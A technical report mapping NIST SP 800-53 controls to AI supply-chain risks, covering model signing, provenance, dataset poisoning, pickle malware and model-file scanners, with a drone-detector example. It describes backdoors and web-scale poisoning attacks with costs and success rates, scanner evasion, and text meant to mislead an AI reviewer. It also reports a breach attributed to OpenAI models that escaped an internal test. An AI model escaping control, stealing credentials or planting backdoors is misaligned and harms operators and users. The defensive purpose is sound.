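The supply-chain guidance that cyber agencies from eight countries issued in March 2026 also treats poisoned training data as a supply-chain problem. This is closer to MITRE's supplier rows than to MITRE's data-poisoning row, which lists no SR controls. The guidance does not select controls from SP 800-53, so a US agency must map it to specific controls before an assessor can check against it.

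### Changes to the model

The drone agency retrains its detector every quarter, and the lists contradict each other on the controls for such changes. Kressel and colleagues call change management and configuration management "critically important for models", but they apply CM-3, the control on approving changes, only to the environment and the platform. Their 100 controls omit CM-4, which requires analyzing a change before making it.

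DoD applies both to models, along with CM-3(2), which covers testing and documenting a change, and CM-4(1), which covers analyzing it in a separate environment. The same list includes CM-5(4), which requires two people to authorize a change. At the agency, this would prevent an engineer from replacing the detector's weights alone.

NIST's drafts are most useful on configuration management. NIST asks organizations to consider adding machine-learning libraries, data and pipeline configurations, and the files that define the model to the baseline configuration that CM-2 requires. For CM-4, it warns that minor configuration changes "could significantly alter model behavior", so the impact analysis should cover software libraries, the data pipeline and the model's behavior.

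Under the MITRE list, the agency could document a change to its training server and leave the new batch of labels out of the process, which would be hard to justify under the NIST drafts. However, the value of an impact analysis depends on its tests, and a backdoor in the new labels would not change the ordinary test score.

### What NIST takes for granted

NIST assumes the moderate baseline is already in place, which keeps the overlay short and focused on what AI adds. Five of the 11 drafted entries are already in that baseline, but NIST included them to explain how they apply to AI. The other six are additions to it.

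The 11 drafts also leave the controls' requirements unchanged. They all add explanatory discussion, and the draft for RA-5, on vulnerability scanning, also fills in the blank for when the organization should scan: when it deploys the system, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. An agency that met the old wording would still comply, though an assessor could use the new discussion to ask better questions.

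The assumption causes trouble in two situations. The first is a low-impact system, which doesn't have the whole moderate baseline. In MITRE's summary, SI-7, SI-10, SC-8 and CM-3 start at moderate, so a low-impact system could use the overlay and have none of them.

The drone agency is in the other situation. Its moderate system has SI-7, but nobody checks the weights if the agency left them off its list. One sentence in the draft text for SI-7 could fix this by naming weights and datasets as items to list. NIST has asked for comments on the assumption and says it intends to revisit it.

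Agencies are still waiting for that text. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for public comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, it moved the target to the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June 2026. NIST's project page, last updated on October 20, includes the original concept paper and the January outline but no public draft.

A planned volume for AI developers could matter more for pretrained weights, since the model's publisher is in the best position to prevent poisoning. NIST proposes, "resources pending", to match SP 800-53 controls there to its existing list of security-critical model artifacts.

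NIST's two example uses also leave a gap, because neither involves an outside company that labels data. One model predicts when equipment will need maintenance, and the other screens job applicants. Both systems keep learning from results, such as a repair that proved necessary or a hire that worked out, and those results serve as the labels. MITRE's table has no row for labels, and DoD mentions altered labels only as part of a wider attack.

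### Controls for each artifact

DoD says there is "currently no one-size-fits-all answer" to what evidence is enough. It expects a model's documentation to include where the model came from, how it was trained, scan and test results, and records of changes. This evidence goes into the package for the system that hosts the model, and the authorizing official decides on the whole package. The model does not get a separate authorization to operate.

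Kressel and colleagues say that when another company hosts a model, the provider and the customer usually share responsibility for a control. The agency has to determine which parts of the control it can inherit and which it must carry out itself. SA-9, which covers external services, is the natural place to record this.

The table below combines the mappings. Its evidence column draws on MITRE's interview questions and DoD's list, with additions where those sources leave gaps. The row for labels is an inference, since neither MITRE nor DoD treats labels separately. That row takes PS-3 (screening personnel) and AU-10 (proving who did what) from DoD's development list.

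| Artifact | Main controls | Evidence an assessor would accept | Threat left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | SI-7, SI-10, SR-3, SR-4 | Hashes taken on arrival and a recent check against them; a record of the data's source, holders and changes | Data poisoned before it arrived; scenes staged for the camera |
| Labels | SR-3, SR-6, SI-4, SI-10, AU-10, PS-3 | A review of the labeling vendor; a log that ties each label to a worker; a second team's results on a sample | A few dozen bad labels outside the sample; correct labels on poisoned images |
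| Pretrained weights | SR-3, SR-4, SR-4(3), SR-6, SI-3, SI-7 | A hash or signature that matches the publisher's; a supplier review; malware scans; test results | A backdoor trained in before publication, with or without the publisher's knowledge |
| Hosted third-party model | SA-9, SR-6, SR-8 | A written division of controls between provider and agency; contract terms on notice of compromises and model changes; the agency's own tests of each version | Planted behavior in weights the agency can't inspect; changes the provider doesn't announce |
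| Training pipeline | AC-6, CM-2, CM-3, CM-4, CM-5, SI-4 | An approved list of code, libraries, data and settings; change requests with impact analyses; access lists that include automated accounts; training logs | An insider with approved access; a properly approved training run on poisoned data |

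## What do hashing and signing of datasets and weights prove?

An assessor reviewing a dataset or a set of weights is most likely to see a hash as evidence, perhaps with a signature over it. Both take little compute, and cryptographers have understood them for decades. A matching hash shows only that the file is the same as an earlier copy, and a valid signature shows only that someone holding a particular key signed it.

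A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one weight out of 40 million gives a string that looks nothing like the original. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash, and trying files at random would take about $2^{256}$ attempts.

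A dishonest publisher has an easier task, because they can choose both files. They need to find any two files with the same hash, which takes about $2^{128}$ attempts with SHA-256. That is still infeasible, but an ordinary computer can find such a pair for MD5, an older function that some download pages still list. The publisher could then submit one file for review and ship the other.

The drone agency has several thousand frames, their labels, and weights that may be split across several files. Its engineers can make a manifest, which lists the path and hash of every file, and then hash the manifest. The resulting hash identifies the whole set, because altering even one label file changes that file's hash, and therefore the manifest and its hash.

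This is only as safe as the place where the engineers keep the string. An intruder who can overwrite the weights can probably overwrite a manifest in the same folder. A digital signature deals with that. The signer has a private key $sk$, which stays secret, and a public key $pk$, which anyone may have. For a manifest $m$:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk,\,m) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Verify}(pk,\,m,\,\sigma) \in \{\text{true},\ \text{false}\}$$

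Without $sk$, the intruder can rewrite the manifest but can't produce a new $\sigma$ that passes.

### The controls behind each check

| Control | What it asks for | With the detector's weights |
|---|---|---|
| SI-7(1) | Integrity checks at startup, after certain events or on a schedule | The server recomputes the hash whenever it loads the detector |
| SI-7(6) | Cryptographic means of detecting changes | The engineers use SHA-256 instead of a parity check |
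| SI-7(15) | Cryptographic authentication of software or firmware before installation | The server checks the signature on new weights |
| CM-14 | No installation of listed software or firmware without a signature from an approved certificate | The server refuses unsigned weights |
| SR-4(3) | Confirmation that a received component is genuine and unaltered | The engineers check the download against the publisher's signature |
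| SR-11 | Policy and procedures against counterfeit components | The engineers reject a copy that a stranger uploaded under the publisher's name |
| SC-13 | A decision on which cryptography to use for which purpose | The security plan names the hash function and the signature algorithm |

SI-7(6) matters because NIST's discussion of SI-7 accepts parity checks. These detect corruption from a failing disk but not deliberate tampering, since an attacker can adjust the altered file until its parity matches.

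SI-7(15) and CM-14 cover software and firmware, and it isn't clear that a file of weights counts as either. SI-7(15) is only in the high baseline, and CM-14 is in no baseline, so the drone agency's moderate baseline doesn't require its server to reject unsigned weights. To require this, the agency has to add one of the two controls and name the weights in it.

Federal agencies usually meet SC-13 with cryptographic modules that have passed NIST's validation program. A free signing tool relies on whatever cryptographic library is on the machine, so an assessor should ask which library it uses.

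### Signing a model and checking the signature

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that one signature can cover a model's weights, configuration files and datasets together. The accompanying tool works with Sigstore, an OpenSSF project that lets people sign software without managing keys.

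Suppose the publisher signs the pretrained detector with Sigstore. The signing tool writes the path and hash of each file in the model's folder to a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes. The publisher logs in with an ordinary account, such as a Google or GitHub account. Sigstore checks the login and issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key and expires within minutes. The tool signs the manifest, records the signature in a public log and deletes the private key. It saves the signature in a small separate file, so the model's own files don't change.

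Publishers can also sign with their own keys or certificates, and *model-signing 1.1.1*, the tool's documentation, describes support for hardware devices that hold keys. An agency signing its own detector would probably prefer one of these options or a private copy of Sigstore, because Sigstore's public log shows who signed something and when.

To verify the download, the agency's engineers give the tool the folder and the signature file. They also enter the identity they expect and the login provider that confirms it, as in the commands shown in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. The tool checks that the certificate is genuine, names that identity and was valid when the log recorded the signature. It then checks the signature on the manifest, hashes every file again and compares the results with the manifest, and verification fails if any file has changed or is missing.

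A signature check can easily miss a tampered model if engineers don't know who should have signed it. Anyone with an account can sign a model, including someone who adds a backdoor to a copy and uploads it under a similar name, and that signature will be valid. Engineers need to learn the expected signer's identity from a source other than the download page.

An old, flawed version can also keep its valid signature after the publisher releases a fix. Denis (2026), in *Minisign 2 is here*, describes how his file-signing tool handles this by signing a timestamp or version number along with the file. If an intruder put last year's detector back on the agency's server, it would pass a check based only on who signed it. The server should also compare the detector's hash with that of the version the agency approved under CM-3.

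Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that turned one stolen login token into permanent signing access, even though Sigstore's certificates last only minutes, which should have limited the damage from such a theft.

Few publishers seem to sign their models. Hugging Face, a large public repository, lets uploaders sign with GPG keys, an older system. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), says that uploaders rarely did so, probably because managing the keys is laborious and signing slows the upload. Sigstore removes much of that work. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the OpenSSF format, says that NVIDIA's NGC catalog and Google's Kaggle are adopting the format. Nobody seems to have published a count of signed models, and engineers who download from a public repository can expect a hash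 at best. A hash on the same page as the file will reveal a damaged download but not a hijacked account, because the hijacker can replace both the file and the hash.

### Records of how the weights came about

An intruder on the agency's training server could alter the weights just before the engineers sign them, and the signature would then cover the altered file. Nesbitt (2026) likewise points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that a recorded hash of an ordinary software package shows that the bytes haven't changed since someone recorded the hash, not that they were ever the right bytes.

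Signed build records narrow this gap, and two projects define most of how they work. In-toto defines a signed statement about a file, which it identifies by hash. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what the statement should include about how a build system produced the file, and how well that system must protect the statement from tampering. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, a bill of materials lists what is in an artifact, while signed provenance also covers how it was made.

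For the drone detector, the record would hold hashes of the new weights and of the pretrained weights, frames, labels, training code and settings used to produce them. It would also name the system that ran the training, and that system would sign the record so that an engineer couldn't easily forge one. An assessor could then trace the weights file in use back to the exact batch of labels. If someone trained a detector on a laptop and copied it to the server, no record would contain its hash.

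Each data preparation step, such as removing duplicates, relabeling or rotating images, produces a new dataset with a new hash, and Chaudhuri and colleagues want each step recorded. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends a manifest with the version, origin and hashes of each data source, and a cryptographic record of the proportions in which the trainers mixed them. It also recommends signing every checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training) and verifying it before the next stage. Different teams often run the stages, and an insider with access to the storage between stages could alter the weights.

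The tools for models are not finished. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a developer who posts as ralphbean points out that a model signature, a SLSA record and a bill of materials can all take the form of in-toto statements. But *signing ml artifacts* lists signed provenance only as a goal for future releases of the OpenSSF library. An agency that wants the whole chain now will have to assemble it itself, which would meet much of SR-4.

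### Converted weights

Engineers often change a model's file after training without meaning to change how the model behaves. Quantizing stores each weight with fewer bits so the model fits on a smaller processor, such as one aboard a drone. With a step of 0.01, for example, a weight of 0.7312 becomes the whole number 73, which stands for 0.73. A quantized truck detector will probably find almost the same trucks as before, but its file has a completely different hash and the publisher's signature no longer matches.

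Converting weights to another file format changes the file's hash even if every number stays the same. Engineers can avoid this by hashing the numbers instead of the file. Quantizing changes the numbers themselves, and a hash can't show whether they changed because of rounding or sabotage.

The agency is safest if it verifies the publisher's original, quantizes it in-house, signs the result and keeps a record linking the two hashes. Simple rounding gives the same output every time, so an assessor can repeat the conversion and compare the results. If the engineers download a version quantized by a stranger, the publisher's signature is no evidence about that version.

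### Attested hardware and proofs of training

A build record is only as trustworthy as the machine that signs it. Whoever administers that machine could make it sign a false record, which is a concern if the agency pays a contractor to do the training.

Some processors support attestation, in which the processor hashes software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. If the attested software also hashes the training data as it reads them, the contractor can't substitute other code or images undetected. The agency then has to trust the manufacturer instead of the contractor. It also has to worry about physical access, since researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such processors in the laboratory.

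Customers can sometimes check ordinary software by rebuilding it from source and confirming that the result is identical. Training a model rarely gives exactly the same result twice, because parallel processors add numbers in varying order and the small rounding differences build up. A proof of training therefore allows approximate matches. The trainer saves checkpoints and records which examples were used between them. A verifier repeats the training for a few of these intervals and checks that the weights end up close to the next checkpoint. Because the verifier has to allow some difference, a dishonest trainer may be able to hide small changes. Cryptographers have also devised proofs that don't require repeating the training or revealing the data, but producing one takes far more computation than the training itself.

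The drone detector is small enough that the agency could run its own fine-tuning. Repeating the pretraining would be harder, because the agency does not have the publisher's data and probably does not have the computers to do it.

Even a perfect proof would establish only that these weights came from this training program and this data. The contractor's 90 mislabeled frames would pass all these checks, and a signature over the poisoned data would still be valid.

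### What hashes can do for web data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks on public datasets, and hashes stop only one of them.

Some large image datasets are distributed as lists of web links. LAION-400M, for example, has about 408 million links, each with a caption, and anyone who wants to train on it downloads the images from the original sites. When a site's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve whatever images they like from the old links. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the list's creators and those who download the images later see different content.

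At 2023 prices, an attacker could spend $60 on lapsed domains and control at least 0.01% of any dataset in the study for a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. With $1,000, the attacker could control at least 0.05%, or about 200,000 images in LAION-400M. COYO-700M, a similar dataset, was released during the study. On its first day, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of it, because some domains had lapsed while its makers spent almost a year collecting the links.

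The researchers bought a few domains from each dataset and logged the requests without serving any images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and left the captions unchanged. A model trained on this copy gave the attacker's chosen label to a targeted picture 60% of the time. Attacks intended to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as obscene worked more than 90% of the time.

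Hashes prevent this completely if the dataset's makers are honest and hash the images when they first build the list. The download program then hashes each image it receives and discards any that don't match. After the researchers contacted them, the makers of six datasets added SHA-256 hashes. Three datasets that appeared after the study's first version still had none. Two older face datasets already included hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. An assessor who finds hashes in a dataset should therefore ask which program, if any, checks them.

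Strict checking also throws away a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, apparently mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded them. A search for signs that someone had already carried out the attack found none. A hash that tolerates small edits would keep more images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes it.

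The second attack targets datasets distributed as snapshots. Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of its English edition twice a month, and many developers train on it. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time seldom lasts until the snapshot. But the snapshot program goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the researchers could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach a given article. An attacker can make an edit just before then, and it will stay in the snapshot permanently even though editors undo it on the live site.

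Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits, without making any themselves, that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles, and into as many as 25.3% in one of the other languages. They expected editing limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below those figures, but even a tiny fraction of 6.5% would be more than enough for the attacks in their experiments.

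Hashing and signing a Wikipedia snapshot lets every developer confirm that they have an exact copy, but it doesn't protect them from a bad edit the snapshot already contains. Changing the collection process would help. If the snapshot program visited articles in random order over 24 hours, and editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, about 90% of articles would be safe from a single bad edit. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. A general crawl of the web has no trusted editor and no original copy to compare with, and the researchers had no complete defense for it.

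The drone agency also has a schedule. If it always films the coast for retraining in the first week of the quarter, anyone who notices can stage a scene for the cameras that week. Varying the dates would make this harder and takes almost no effort.

### Post-quantum signatures and the December 2026 disclosures

Almost all signatures today use RSA or elliptic curves, which rely on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Its owner could then work out a publisher's private key from the public one and sign altered weights in the publisher's name. Hash functions such as SHA-256 don't have this weakness. NIST's main replacement for these signatures is ML-DSA, which relies on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

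NIST's migration plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), includes code signing among the uses to migrate. The plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). National security systems have less time, since their new purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

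MITRE found that signatures have been slower to move to post-quantum algorithms than the methods that protect data in transit, according to *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026). One reason is size. The smallest signature from ML-DSA, a post-quantum scheme, takes 2,420 bytes, while one from the widely used elliptic-curve scheme Ed25519 takes 64 (Ivezic, 2026, *Cloudflare Adds Post-Quantum DNSSEC to 1.1.1.1 Resolver*). The larger size is a real problem for internet address lookups, but it hardly matters for model weights that fill gigabytes. Model signing should therefore be one of the easier things to move once certificate systems and key devices support the new algorithms. Some software supply-chain tools already support them, including one described in *Determinate Systems is moving to post-quantum cryptography* (Christensen, 2026).

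In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name any algorithm. They wrote that there is no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected, and they plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. NIST (2026) told organizations to speed up the transition to these standards, starting with high-risk and critical systems.

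The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators to look for a list of algorithms that included Ed25519 and, by implication, the elliptic curve P-256, but still allowed RSA and the larger curve P-384 as stopgaps. Valsorda (2026), who maintains a major cryptography library, concluded from this in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, adds that a source told the security writer Bruce Schneier that P-256 was broken, in cryptographers' broad sense of the word. None of this is official, but Valsorda's reading is plausible enough to plan for.

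It would affect signed models directly, since Sigstore's clients have normally signed with P-256 keys. Sigstore's short-lived certificates help somewhat, because a forger would also have to fake a log entry from the few minutes when the certificate was valid. But the log also depends on signatures, so this protection could fail too.

The lattice problems behind ML-DSA also drew scrutiny that week, after Anthropic published separate research on them. NIST remains confident in its standards, and outside cryptographers saw no threat to cryptography in use, as Soghoian reports. A publisher who is still concerned could use SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, which relies only on hash functions. Its signatures are even larger than ML-DSA's, but this is a minor drawback when signing a model. However, SLH-DSA is not on the NSA's list for national security systems.

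No public evidence suggests a problem with hash functions. The agency's engineers can verify the signatures on their weights and datasets now, record the SHA-256 hashes in a manifest, and keep it somewhere an intruder can't reach. If someone later learns to forge the publisher's signature, the engineers can still use the hashes to tell whether their copy has changed. They can sign the manifest again with ML-DSA once their tools support it.

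## Can malware controls catch harmful code inside a model file?

The agency's engineers can't tell from a valid signature on the detector's weights whether the file is safe to open. Many model files contain instructions as well as numbers, and those instructions can run any program on the computer that loads them. An attacker who exploits this may want the engineer's passwords or a way into the agency's network, and may have no interest in what the detector learned. The attack can succeed before the detector processes its first frame.

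### How loading a file can run code

A model in use consists of objects in a program's memory, such as layers, settings and arrays of weights. Serialization turns these objects into a file, and deserialization rebuilds them when someone loads the file. Most machine-learning developers work in Python, which has a built-in serialization format called pickle.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small interpreter inside Python. Most are routine, such as making a list or adding a number to it. But some objects can only be rebuilt by a particular function, so the instructions can also import almost any Python function and call it with values stored in the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have publicly warned about this since 2011. An attacker can choose a function that runs operating-system commands and supply the command, which runs with the permissions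 of whoever loaded the file. The remaining instructions can then rebuild a working detector, so the engineer has no reason to suspect anything.

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists several formats besides pickle that are open to injected code, including joblib, dill, HDF5 and ONNX. But Kellas and colleagues found that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle, and they know of no real attacks through ONNX.

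### Formats that hold only numbers

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as a safer alternative. A safetensors file has a header giving the name, shape and position of each array, followed by the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no instruction for calling a function. New Zealand's NCSC and its partner agencies recommend such formats and say they rarely have significant downsides.

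The file doesn't describe how to compute with the numbers, though, so the engineers need separate code for that. They have probably already installed a library with the code for a common detector, but the publisher of an unusual one may put Python files next to the weights. A widely used loading library will download and run those files if the engineer turns on the `trust_remote_code` option.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such custom code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74% of the total. Two smaller collections, PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab (mainly object detection and other vision models), relied on it for every model. Some developers thought the option only allowed the library to load metadata. In the study, pickle scanners and an antivirus program reported nothing in the code that runs at loading, but these tools mainly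 look for malicious content in serialized files, so a clean result is weak evidence that the Python files are safe.

Datasets can also contain code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an intruder got into the company's systems in July 2026 through a malicious dataset. The dataset exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's software, which ran loading code from outside and processed a template in the dataset's configuration file in a way that let the intruder run code. The intruder then stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) attributes the attack to OpenAI models that had escaped from an internal test. Hugging Face closed both routes and found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. Storing weights in safetensors would not protect the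 drone agency from this kind of attack if its training pipeline runs code that comes with a dataset.

Software packages can also contain harmful code. New Zealand's NCSC warns about harmful code in scripts that run after installation, and describes a 2024 case in which installing a compromised AI library also installed cryptocurrency-mining malware. In Defense One's *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (2026), a manager at Amazon Web Services describes attackers who build a history of useful contributions before slipping in malicious code. Some of this code stays inactive until a user mistypes a prompt or someone adds another piece of code. The article doesn't name an affected package or indicate how common these attacks are.

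### How many unsafe files are there?

Kellas and colleagues studied Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of them contained a pickle file, and 21% offered the model only in that format. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar popularity threshold but included only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Of those 10,023 repositories, 9.3% used pickle, for a total of 9,544 files.

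These figures suggest that publishers of new models are moving away from pickle, but they don't show that its overall share fell from 44.9% to 9.3%. Qin and colleagues left out older models, which people still download. They also checked whether doubtful files really needed pickle, whereas Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions.

It is much harder to say how many files are malicious. Kellas and colleagues cite earlier research that found the rate of malicious uploads to Hugging Face rose fivefold in a year. Researchers have found files there that steal credentials or give an attacker remote control of the computer. But the test collection that Kellas and colleagues assembled had only 84 malicious models, some of which researchers had made. Qin and colleagues later found that one of the 84 was harmless. They also inspected 706 of the recent pickle files by hand, including all 21 that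 Hugging Face had labeled "unsafe", and found nothing malicious.

Known malicious files therefore seem rare among popular models. However, these collections can't show how many malicious files have gone unnoticed, and loading just one could compromise the drone agency's network.

### SI-3: scanning the file

SI-3, the control on malicious code, is in all three baselines. It requires organizations to scan files where they enter the system and to decide what happens when the scanner finds something. For the pretrained weights, the engineers would need a scanner that can parse model formats, and they would run it before anyone loads the file.

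Qin and colleagues tested three such scanners, along with their own tool, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. Each scanner's error rates exclude files it could not scan.

| Scanner | Method | Files scanned | False alarms on harmless files | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | List of forbidden functions | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses | Lists of forbidden and allowed functions | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
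| Fickling | List of allowed functions | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | A language model's judgment of how the file uses each suspicious function | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

PickleScan's zero is less impressive than it looks because the tool failed to scan seven of the malicious files. ModelScan and Fickling also failed to scan them. The attackers had packaged their code in those files so that a machine-learning library would find and run it but the scanners would not. An agency that lets a file through when a scan fails would have let in all seven.

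In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a test on synthetic files. They grouped copies of the same file, which left 135 cases labeled harmless or malicious. ModelScan's verdicts were all correct, but it reached one in only 67 cases and gave none for 48 of the 70 malicious ones. Another scanner, ModelAudit, caught all 70 but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless cases. Many of those contained constructs that could run code, so the warnings weren't baseless, but they would give an engineer little help in choosing a file.

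A model file can also be labeled safe without being scanned. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face labeled two malicious test files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported their format, Skops. The agency's procedure should treat an unsupported format or an unfinished scan as a reason to reject the file.

The drone detector is also close to the worst case for false alarms. Most of the 21 harmless files that Hugging Face labeled "unsafe" were versions of YOLO, a popular family of object detectors. They use a general-purpose Python function that attackers also find useful, and ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling each flagged all 21. Engineers who see this warning on every detector they download will soon ignore it. SI-3 requires the organization to deal with false alarms, so the security plan should name someone who can inspect a flagged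 file and decide whether to clear it.

DITTO does much better because it checks how the file uses a function, not only whether the function's name appears. But Qin and colleagues built both the tool and the test, and the results depend heavily on which language model DITTO uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, an older and smaller OpenAI model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. Those were mostly or entirely obvious demonstrations that did no real damage. With a small Gemini model, it made no mistakes. An attacker could also add text to the file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted one such attempt, but the Amazon manager expects more attackers to try to fool AI reviewers.

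### CM-7(5): allowing only approved code

CM-7(5) requires an organization to list the programs that may run and block all others. It is in the moderate baseline, so the drone agency already has it, but a typical implementation won't stop a malicious pickle file. The operating system confirms that Python is an approved program, and Python then carries out the instructions in the file.

The control helps only if the engineers apply it to what Python loads. The simplest rule is to accept weights only in safetensors and to keep `trust_remote_code` off. If they must load a pickle, they can use the "weights-only" loader in PyTorch, the library most developers use to build models. This loader permits only a short list of functions and has been the default since PyTorch 2.6.

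Kellas and colleagues tested it on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones. It blocked all the malicious models but accepted only 157 of the harmless ones, and none of the 63 YOLO detectors among them. Their own loader, PickleBall, uses a separate list for each library, built by analyzing that library's source code. It also blocked all the malicious models, and it accepted 201 of the harmless ones, including 19 of the YOLO detectors.

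An engineer whose detector won't load with PyTorch's safe loader can disable the safe loader, and some libraries do so automatically to keep their models working. An assessor who reads "PyTorch 2.6 or later" in the security plan should therefore ask for the code to be searched for places that disable it.

The loading software can also have flaws. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) describes how a flaw in a library of pretrained vision models let a malicious file run code when someone opened it. A researcher reported the flaw in February 2026, and the public advisory followed on July 30. Version 1.0.26 fixes it, so the approved list needs to specify version numbers as well as library names.

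### SI-7(15): authenticating code before installation

SI-7(15) may not cover a file of weights, but it clearly covers the Python files and packages that come with one. If the agency adds this control to its moderate baseline, the server will not install a loading library or custom model code without a valid signature.

Custom code needs particular care because the loading library may fetch the latest version from the publisher each time. If someone hijacks the publisher's account after an engineer has reviewed the code, the library could fetch and run code the engineer never saw. The agency can prevent this by copying the code into its own repository, reviewing that copy, signing it and blocking downloads from the original source. Engineers can then check the signature to confirm that the server is running the code they reviewed.

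### SC-39 and SC-44: isolation and trial execution

SC-39 requires the system to keep running processes separate. It is in every baseline, and ordinary operating systems already separate processes, so the agency can meet it without model-specific measures. But a process an engineer starts can usually read that engineer's files and saved passwords. Useful isolation for the pretrained weights means loading the file under a separate account that has no network access or credentials and can write to only one folder. The agency has to arrange this itself, since Siddiq and colleagues found that none of the five model-sharing platforms they studied fully isolates custom code while it loads.

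SC-44, which no baseline includes, goes further by requiring a detonation chamber, an isolated environment where people can open a suspicious file and watch what happens. The engineers would load the weights there and look for behavior a detector doesn't need, such as opening a network connection or reading a password file.

Whether malware controls catch harmful code in a model file depends on what behavior they watch for. ModelTracer, a research tool, loads a model and raises an alarm if it starts another program, opens a network connection or changes a file's permissions. In the test by Kellas and colleagues, it flagged none of the harmless models but missed 40 of the 84 malicious ones. Some of the malicious models only read and wrote files in ordinary ways, which ModelTracer did not treat as suspicious. A short trial could also miss code that waits for a later trigger.

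The agency can also use the chamber to convert the file. The engineers load the pickle there, save the weights as safetensors, take out only the new file and wipe the environment. This leaves behind any code in the pickle, including code that never ran during the trial. That code could still change the weights during the conversion, but a malicious publisher could have changed them before uploading the file. As with quantized weights, the engineers need to record which original the new file came from.

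### Malware hidden in the weights

New Zealand's NCSC also describes how an attacker can hide pieces of malware in a model's weights, which antivirus software may not scan. A weight is often 32 bits long, and overwriting the last eight changes its value by less than 0.004%. A detector with 40 million such weights can therefore hold 40 megabytes of hidden data with little effect on what it detects.

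Malware hidden in a model's weights can't run by itself. Another program has to collect the pieces, reassemble them and execute the result, so the attacker still needs a pickle instruction, some custom code or another foothold on the server. Blocking those routes leaves the malware inert. Quantizing the weights would probably destroy it, because rounding discards the small differences that encode it. The NCSC also recommends pruning (removing some of the weights) and fine-tuning, but warns that such changes often make the model perform worse.

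### Why these controls suit harmful code

The agency can prevent most of these attacks without recognizing malicious code. Code in a downloaded model can do harm only if a program executes it, and engineers can list the limited number of ways this can happen, then remove or restrict each one. They can convert pickle files to safetensors, let the server run only code the agency has reviewed, and process outside templates with software that can't execute commands. Attacks that use loader flaws or compromised packages will still get past some of these measures, but agencies face the same problems with other software and already have procedures for patching and isolating it.

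This approach won't work against a backdoor in the weights, because the engineers can't remove the weights and still have a detector. Lan and colleagues likewise say that scanners can't establish that a model's weights are free of backdoors. A detector trained to miss painted trucks would pass through conversion, scanning and isolation unchanged, because it contains no harmful code.

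## What can a bill of materials for an AI system tell an assessor?

Signature checks and malware scans deal with files the engineers already know about. They don't help if nobody remembers which pretrained weights went into last year's detector or which company labeled the frames. A software bill of materials (SBOM) keeps that kind of record as a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, with each component's own components nested below it.

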